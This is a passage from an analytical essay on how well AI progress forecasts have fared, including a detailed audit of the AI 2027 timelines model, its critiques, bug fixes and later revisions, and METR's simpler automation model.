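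The right-hand column is partly guesswork, since OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. Still, the source he thought might contribute most added nothing to the official result. The method worked, but the researchers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. His total was accurate partly because errors on separate inputs offset one another, which the outcome score alone would not have shown.

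A larger test came from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), published that September, covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI:

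| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad row were scored as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores would be 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

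Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. They also overestimated some technologies. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The simple rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, a forecaster who departs from the trend, as the agency's panel does, should explain why.

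Forecasters who expected fast progress did better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly newcomers to the field recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
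|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

They did much worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date, as the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, and actual growth was about 4.8 times. The result was 1.9 times the forecast, and the baseline and the growth rate each account for a factor of about 1.4. A register would have exposed the stale baseline on the day of the survey, but the error in the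 growth rate could only be found by waiting.

### Forecasts scored in 2026

In October 2026, Todd, who had taken part in the LEAP panel, published a review of how his forecasts and the other panelists' had fared. In 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent by 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. The best systems reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year early. The panel's other members had forecast even lower scores. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 percent on the panel's version of that benchmark by 2030.

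The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI did this in September 2026. He had forecast a 7 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2027, which gave him a Brier score of 0.86.

He names two faulty inputs. The first was his growth rate. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often set the rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. The second was measuring benchmark gains in percentage points, which made a rise from 2 to 4 percent look the same as a rise from 10 to 12. He now treats a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to one from 10 to 20.

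That second correction sounds like a clear lesson, but applying it takes another choice. Scores can't double past 100 percent, so an analyst might assume instead that the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor each year. Here is what a forecaster at the end of 2025 could have predicted for the end of 2026 by repeating that year's progress on FrontierMath:

| Score at the start of 2025 | Same gain in points | Same growth in odds |
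|---|---|---|
| 2% (before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024) | 79% | 96% |
| 24% (after the announcement) | 57% | 60% |

The top right cell matches the 94 percent, but anyone who adopts its method for that reason has fitted a model to a known answer. The method needs a test on another benchmark. All four cells are far above 32 percent, so Todd was wrong about the pace as well as the scale.

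His forecast for METR's 80 percent horizon, 6 hours by the end of 2026, was on course in October, while most panellists had expected 3 hours. This doesn't show that aggressive forecasts are more accurate in general, because he also expected $225 billion in annual revenue at the leading companies by December, which may prove too high. He and most others correctly expected little visible effect on GDP and employment so far. AI 2027, a scenario many readers thought wildly fast, has turned out somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75 percent.

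*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's newest published results on timelines, from a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If panellists do reach that agreement before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

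The near-term forecasts were out of date almost immediately. The survey gave panellists a baseline of 1.5 hours for METR's 80 percent time horizon, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The panel's answers imply a doubling time, although it did not forecast one directly. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every 7 months, in line with the past. The median expert then expected 8 hours in 2030, which means 1.2 more doublings over at least three years, or one every 29 months or more. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months. Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's view, and some experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown. Asking for the doubling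 time directly would have revealed those reasons and given the institute an input it could score by next spring instead of in 2030.

AI systems now have track records as forecasters too. Wilson found a near-tie between AI systems and professionals in summer 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that researchers there don't yet know how far the gap has closed. An agency choosing between plans would want to ask conditional questions.

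### From near-term misses to distant events

Almost everyone forecast slower progress by 2026 than occurred. These misses support shorter AGI forecasts, but by less than one might expect from how many there were, and they aren't enough to conclude that AGI will come well before 2050.

Many of the errors in AI benchmark forecasts are the same mistake counted several times. Better general-purpose models raise scores on mathematics, exams and programming together, so a forecaster who underestimated that trend will be wrong on all three. If the errors on the tournament's four AI questions had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent questions. The errors are strong evidence that forecasters set one growth rate too low, but weak evidence about anything else.

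Checking forecasts before their deadline biases the tally towards forecasts that were too low. Suppose ten forecasters each name the score they think AI has an even chance of beating by December, and AI ends up beating five of those scores. By October it may already have beaten four. Those four forecasts are certainly too low, but nobody can yet tell whether the other six are too high, so every error in the early tally is in the same direction. Todd's tally has some of this bias, but the FrontierMath gap is much too large for the bias to explain.

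Benchmarks can also saturate, and Sarma and colleagues write that leading ones often do so within two years of release. AI already scores 94 percent on FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room to register progress. Todd's forecast of 97 percent for 2030 may therefore still score well, even though AI came within 3 points of it more than three years early. His apparent long-range accuracy would then be due to the benchmark's ceiling.

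The tournament offers the most direct evidence on whether short-run skill carries over to long-run forecasts, and it isn't encouraging. The correlations between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. So a reader can't settle the dispute over long-term risk by siding with the most accurate forecasters. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

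In January 2026, Cotra named five AI achievements she gave about an 80 percent chance of happening that year and five harder ones she gave about a 20 percent chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August. By then, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game, earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad and proved new theorems, though it was less clear whether they could write the paper by themselves. No AI had come close to organising a hundred-guest wedding. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted.

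She did not raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes, such as AI taking over AI research, by a matching amount. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. In the register's terms, her near-term scores tested the pace of progress on well-defined tasks. A forecast of automated research also depends on how much of that work is well defined, which none of her ten predictions measured.

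## A worked audit: the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI 2027 forecast has gone through nearly every check described so far, in public and mostly after people had begun to rely on it. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, a leading American company has AI systems that outperform its best programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model that supported the March 2027 date.

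The AI 2027 group regarded 2027 as the single most likely year, but it was not the group's median. Eli Lifland explained in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. In November 2025, the group added a note to its website to clarify this.

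### The April 2025 model

The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will first exist inside the leading AI company, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This definition is far more precise than "human-level AI", but only the company could check whether it had met it.

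The simpler of the model's two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons, using the 80 percent success rate. These are its main inputs, with 80 percent ranges in brackets:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Present horizon | 15 minutes, no range | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years); Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Each forecaster's judgement |
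| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, weighing METR's 7 months for 2019–2025 against 3.5 months since 2024 |
| Growth pattern | Lifland: 45% steady, 45% accelerating, 10% slowing; Jurkovic: 50%, 40%, 10% | Judgement |
| Time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Past price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |
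| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | Lifland: 8.5 times (2.5 to 40); Jurkovic: 5.5 times (2 to 20) | Judgement |

Only the present horizon is a direct measurement. All times are in working time, so 10 years means 20,000 hours, and the two forecasters' required horizons differ by a factor of about 80.

A calculation with Lifland's median inputs shows how much each step contributes. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings.

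| Months from March 2025 | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster than the last |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the 10-year horizon | 73 | 37 |
| With 4 months added for speed and cost, and 1.2 subtracted for the companies' lead | 76 | 40 |
| After AI speeds up AI research | 42 (September 2028) | 22 (January 2027) |

The dates in the last row come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's later post presenting a replacement. The assumed speed-up of research makes one forecast 34 months earlier and the other 18 months earlier, so it matters about as much as the growth pattern.

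Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI systems score 1.5 on RE-Bench, which is roughly what the best human would average. It then adds the months needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work at an AI company, such as handling codebases of 500,000 lines. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and Jurkovic's to 33. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch arrived at 75.

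The forecasters documented their reasoning in enough detail for others to find errors that would otherwise stay hidden. To estimate the gap between tasks with and without automatic feedback, Lifland multiplied three ranges (1 to 18 months, 2 to 10, and 10 to 50 percent) and accepted a language model's answer of 0.8 to 45 months, which has a median of 6. If the three ranges are lognormal, like the others in the model, the median should be 4.2. The error is small compared with the width of the range.

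| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| "All things considered" | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who had read the model's code, published a long critique. The main target was the accelerating curve, to which both forecasters gave at least a 40 percent chance. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the time needed for n doublings is

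months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months without ever passing it. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

which becomes infinite at month 45. For later dates the formula has no meaningful answer, and titotal got a complex number for 2030.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, steady doubling | Months, accelerating |
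|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 23 | 18 |
| 250 hours (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 million working years | 32.9 | 148 | 44 |

The forecasters' estimates of the required horizon differ by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve this changes the date by less than eight months. The date is even less sensitive to the starting horizon. When another reader reset it to 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times too low, the simulation still peaked in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because the steady-growth runs took much longer. On the accelerating curve alone, the change delays reaching Jurkovic's 250-hour horizon by only 15 months.

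The group replied that a test that lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the group's reasons for expecting acceleration concern how hard the next doubling is for a system of a given ability. That is fair, and with this correction the nanosecond system would need about 160 years to reach a 15-minute horizon. A realistic error in the starting horizon is much smaller. If the present horizon had really been 7.5 minutes, the 250-hour date would slip by 1.6 months under the original method and by 5 months under the corrected one. The nanosecond test therefore showed a missing link between the starting horizon and the first doubling time more than an error in the date.

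The evidence for the curve was thin. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed to faster doubling since 2024, but admitted that this rested on few data points. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10 percent rule, the later step takes 63 percent as long as the earlier one, but nobody had measured this for people or for AI systems. Another argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But as titotal pointed out, this means progress has been slower than the release dates suggest, which counts against a speed-up. The group agreed and removed the argument.

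Later in 2025 it offered a better argument. An AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such a system arrives at some definite date, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The argument holds if horizons are relative to human performance, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts, and growth could stay exponential until shortly before the system arrives. Lifland's experience of coding suggested that the acceleration would start when horizons reached projects lasting weeks or months. He concluded that the formula accelerates too early, but kept it because he found no better one that was as simple.

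titotal also drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data, given some reason to discount the points that didn't match, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' required horizons:

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
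| Steady, at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady, at the 2019–2025 pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. Measurements have since narrowed the choice a little. METR's 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos, in May 2026, came 14 months after the model's starting point. A doubling time of 7 months would have given 1 hour, so the old pace did badly. The accelerating curve, without any help from AI research, gives 2.9 hours, and steady doubling every 4 months gives 2.8. METR had also revised its method in the meantime, so one result can't separate those two.

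The two curves should be easy to tell apart by September 2027, when the steady one gives a horizon of 45 hours and the accelerating one 345, provided somebody can still measure horizons that long. Kokotajlo worried in the December post that METR would have nearly given up on measuring them by then, because building longer tasks and timing people on them gets exponentially more expensive.

### Differences between the description and the code

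The description of the benchmarks-and-gaps method included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted a score of 1.5 sometime in 2026. The code used each forecaster's own date range instead of this fit, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Both ranges were in the description, so a careful reader could have worked this out, but most would have assumed the input came from the data.

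The fit was also less informative than it looked, because the modellers had chosen its ceiling of about 2.0 themselves. They tried ceilings of 1.75 and 2.25 and wrote that the change made little difference. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never reach 1.5. In December 2025 the group added the words "within this range" to the sentence about the ceiling. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a forum copy of the forecast without the later edits, still has the unqualified sentence, so readers can compare the two versions to see what the group first documented.

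A more consequential error was in the speed-up of research. The modellers meant to raise it gradually from 1.1 times in 2025 to 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives. Halfway through, the code used the geometric mean of the two numbers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had intended to interpolate only the part above 1, because a speed-up of 1 means no help from AI:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

titotal found the problem by running the equation backwards. For 2022 it gave a speed-up of about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that they made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster. Correcting the formula moved the median nine months later. The group could have run this backward test before publication, and it later wrote that doing so would have exposed the bug.

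The group's most widely shared graph also had problems. Its caption stated that each doubling got 15 percent easier, while the model used 10 percent, and the curve did not come from the model. Lifland had meant to replace it with a real simulation run but ran out of time. When new AI systems landed near this curve, members of the group presented them as weak evidence for the forecast. They later found a bug in the graph's code. They argued that the mistake had worked against them, because the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical model run and so harder for new systems to match.

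The "all things considered" dates were the forecasters' real opinions, but they received the least documentation. The April description attributed them to factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy, without stating how much each factor added. The adjustment moved Lifland's date by one to three years. It may well have been the best judgement in the forecast, but nobody else could check or dispute it.

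### Whether the conclusion survived

The group paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, another critic, under a bounty scheme for finding mistakes. These are the medians from the time horizon method with Lifland's inputs:

| Version | Median | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | – |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | Changes that Johnson suggested or inspired |
| With the speed-up formula corrected | November 2029 | titotal's backward test |

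The largest part of the May change, 13 months, came from accounting for diminishing returns to software research, which the original model had left out. Giving acceleration a lower chance at short horizons and a higher one at long horizons added 5 months, and the remaining changes were smaller. All 27 months came from repairing the model, not from new evidence about AI.

The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 dropped from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that their conclusion still holds, because they had only called 2027 a serious possibility. They also hold that a flawed explicit model is better than none. In Lifland's example, someone who ignores AI timelines when deciding whether to go to law school is in effect assuming that powerful AI is far off. A written model shows where a view comes from and lets other people improve it. They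 compare it to war games over Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though no game predicts the war.

titotal's objection does not depend on the date. In physics, people expect a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. titotal thought that the graphs and simulations made guesses look like research, and had seen people base life decisions on them. The better course, on this view, is to choose plans that work whatever happens. Lifland agrees with that as a rule of thumb, but answers that nobody can choose such plans without some idea of which outcomes are plausible.

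Both arguments have force, but they concern different uses of the model. The corrected version still supports a claim like "don't rule out 2027", and FutureSearch's later dates don't contradict that. It can't support much stronger claims, because the 30 percent follows largely from the required horizon and growth pattern that Lifland chose. The model could therefore help someone decide whether to prepare for a possible early date, but not determine whether the chance is 15 percent or 30. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which would have helped readers in April.

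### The Automated Coder

At the end of December 2025 the group replaced the model and made its main outcome the Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. A company with only these systems and no human coders would develop AI as fast as one with only human coders and no AI, while using at most 5 percent of its computing power. The new definition drops the old requirement of 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, so the milestone comes earlier than a superhuman coder. The old 2027 date and any new date for an Automated Coder therefore refer to different events.

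*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* avoids this mistake by comparing both models on the old milestone. With median inputs and accelerating growth, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The reasons, in approximate terms, are:

| Reason for the five-year shift | Years |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 |
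| Computing power for experiments now included in the model | 1 |
| New values for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 |

About 0.6 years of the last row came from horizons growing more slowly than the median inputs predicted. The group concluded that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

Readers can change the inputs with sliders on a website, and the group ran a sensitivity analysis to find the most influential ones. This time it also documented its personal adjustments. Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and a possible shortage of training data. He also cited experience, since his adjusted April date of 2030 had come to look more sensible than his model's 2028.

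The least certain input is the doubling difficulty growth factor, which is how much AI progress each doubling of the time horizon takes relative to the one before. A factor of 1 means steady growth, and at 0.92, the group's median, each doubling takes 8 percent less progress than the last. When Kokotajlo changed only this factor, setting it to 1, his date for an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the factor at 1 and the recent doubling time of about 4 months, the date was 2030. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that changing this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

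No data can settle its value yet. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks stops at 30 hours, and what matters here is whether the step from one month to two is easier than the step from one day to two. A forecaster might reasonably conclude that the model is useless until someone finds out, but that depends on the decision. For the agency, with a present horizon of 10 hours and a first doubling time of 5 months, making each doubling 10 percent faster than the last has this effect:

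| Target | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 20 months | 17 months |
| 2,000 hours | 38 months | 28 months |

The ordinary procedure takes 24 months. Under either growth pattern, the agency needs borrowed inspectors for the 160-hour target but not for the 2,000-hour one. If the doubling time were 4 months, the pattern would affect the choice, because the 2,000-hour target would be 31 months away with steady growth and 22 with accelerating growth. A more distant target requires more doublings, which accelerating growth can shorten, so the growth pattern dominates a forecast of full automation but hardly affects a nearby milestone.

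### METR's simpler model

Kwa thought that the AI Futures model, with its 33 inputs, was too sensitive to time horizons and too hard to understand. In February 2026 he published an alternative with 8, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Time horizons play no part in it. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from effective compute, C × S, where C is computing power and S is software efficiency:

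f = 1 / (1 + (E/CS)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly more compute leads to more automation. Human researchers do only the tasks that are left, so automating half of them doubles the labour on each of the others. Software then improves at the rate

growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

where L is human labour, α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, and β describes how much harder each improvement gets. Kwa made deliberately cautious assumptions: horizons don't accelerate, AI never automates quite everything, and abundant work on automated tasks can't make up for the others.

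Kwa gives the median date for 99 percent automation as late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his list of observations. A register is supposed to catch small inconsistencies like this.

The model is simple enough to check by hand. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing 5 times a year, and that computing power was growing 2.6 times a year. Effective compute therefore grows 13 times a year. Starting at the middle of the range, 37.5 percent, and using values of 1/v from Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2, the results are:

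| 1/v | Growth in effective compute to go from 50% to 73% of tasks | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | Early 2029 |
| 2.85 | 17 times | Autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 67 times | Mid-2034 |

The calculation leaves out AI speeding up research, which would make the dates earlier, and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa expects after 2029, which would make them later. The middle row is still within about a year of his median.

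In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, 1/v and β have by far the largest effects, and the date moves beyond 2036 only if both are high. Whether research depends more on labour or on computing power matters little in his model, partly because he assumes that each can partly replace the other. The work on compute bottlenecks has not settled whether this assumption holds. He could not test the model against past data because AI automated very little research before 2025.

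METR's note doesn't justify treating the date as independent support for the AI Futures model, even though the two are only a few years apart. Kwa built his version from the AI Futures model, spent about 15 hours on it, and took his input ranges partly from other timelines models and partly from asking around. He did show that the conclusion can be reached without accelerating horizons or most of the 33 inputs. He agreed afterwards that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output.

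### The revisions of 2026

The group now revises its forecasts every few months. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The starting medians are slightly earlier than those in the December post (2030 and mid-2032), so a reader tracking the changes needs a version log as well as the two announcements.

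The reasons for the 2026 changes were of different kinds:

| Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Results for new systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 (spring) | New evidence |
| Switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons (spring) | Changed measurement |
| Doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) (spring) | A mixture of both, plus new analysis of old results |
| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder cut from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo, spring) | New judgement, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 |
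| Speed-up of coding and company revenue added as ways to estimate the date (August) | Changed model |
| Forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible (August) | Changed outcome |

By a rough calculation that assumes steady growth from Claude Opus 4.6's 70-minute horizon, cutting Kokotajlo's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings his date forward by about 18 months, and lowering his required horizon brings it forward by another 6. Lowering the required horizon can be sensible, since a system that does more than its measured horizon suggests is a reason to rethink what that measurement means, but it also means that part of the shift came from changing the target.

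The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates only slightly earlier. It gives two reasons for relying less on time horizons: nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, and people disagree strongly about acceleration. The group's preferred input is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. This is the agency's formula with different quantities:

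months = 5 × log2((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21

which puts the milestone in spring 2028. The required uplift is less uncertain than the required horizon, but the present value is much harder to measure:

| Present uplift | Source | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lower of two estimates from METR's late-2025 trial | 44 |
| 1.2 | Higher estimate from the same trial | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
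| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |

METR considers its figures too low, and staff surveys have tended to be too high, so the values at both ends of the table are unlikely. Estimates of the doubling time also rely on staff surveys. Anthropic's surveys imply about 2 months, or 3.5 after correcting for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers. The survey trend is still informative if staff overestimate by a constant factor, but not if their enthusiasm is also growing.

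Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs for all three, although he did not work out the results beforehand. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs. The agreement would have been stronger evidence if someone outside the group had chosen the inputs for each method.

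The August update also regraded the original scenario and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace, up from 65 and then 75 percent in earlier gradings. The estimate rose partly because the group had removed the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 and the compute forecasts for late 2025 from the predictions it graded. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent.

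The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well, but the next section did not. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects or made acquiring computing power a national priority, and the leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown, according to a survey. The group wondered whether it should have chosen another measure, since AI seemed far more prominent to its members. One reader replied that he trusted the survey more, because forecasters mostly meet people who care about AI. Changing the measure after a wrong prediction is convincing only if the forecaster would have changed it even if the prediction had been right.

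No one has yet scored the April 2025 probabilities themselves, and the main outcome has not been resolved. The first version of the time horizon method, with Lifland's inputs, gave 2026 as the most likely year for that outcome, but in September 2026 people at Google DeepMind still had to contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This is only mild evidence against that version, because its median was August 2027.

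### The audit step by step

| Validation step | What the forecasters and their critics did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing variables for a decision | The group argued that people should plan for early dates as well as late ones | A named decision with a break-even date |
| Defining the outcome | Numerical definition of a superhuman coder; later the Automated Coder | A test that outsiders could apply; a stable condition about deliberate slowdowns |
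| Measuring the inputs | Used METR's horizons, then added coding uplift and revenue | A range for the starting horizon in 2025; horizon data beyond 30 hours; a reliable measure of uplift |
| Obtaining values from experts | Published each forecaster's ranges and reasons, including outsiders from FutureSearch | Test questions, and inputs set before seeing any results |
| Recording assumptions | Published the sources, the code and dated corrections | An explanation of the 2025 "all things considered" dates; a check that the code matched the description |
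| Varying the input values | Reported the effect of each change in May 2025; added sliders in December | A range for the 10% acceleration in the first version |
| Trying other definitions and structures | Compared growth patterns and methods; titotal drew rival curves, and Kwa built a simpler model | A structure and inputs from a team that had not started from the group's model |
| Comparing with events | Graded the scenario's pace and listed its misses; titotal ran the model backwards | A backward test before publication; a fixed list of predictions; scores for the stated probabilities |
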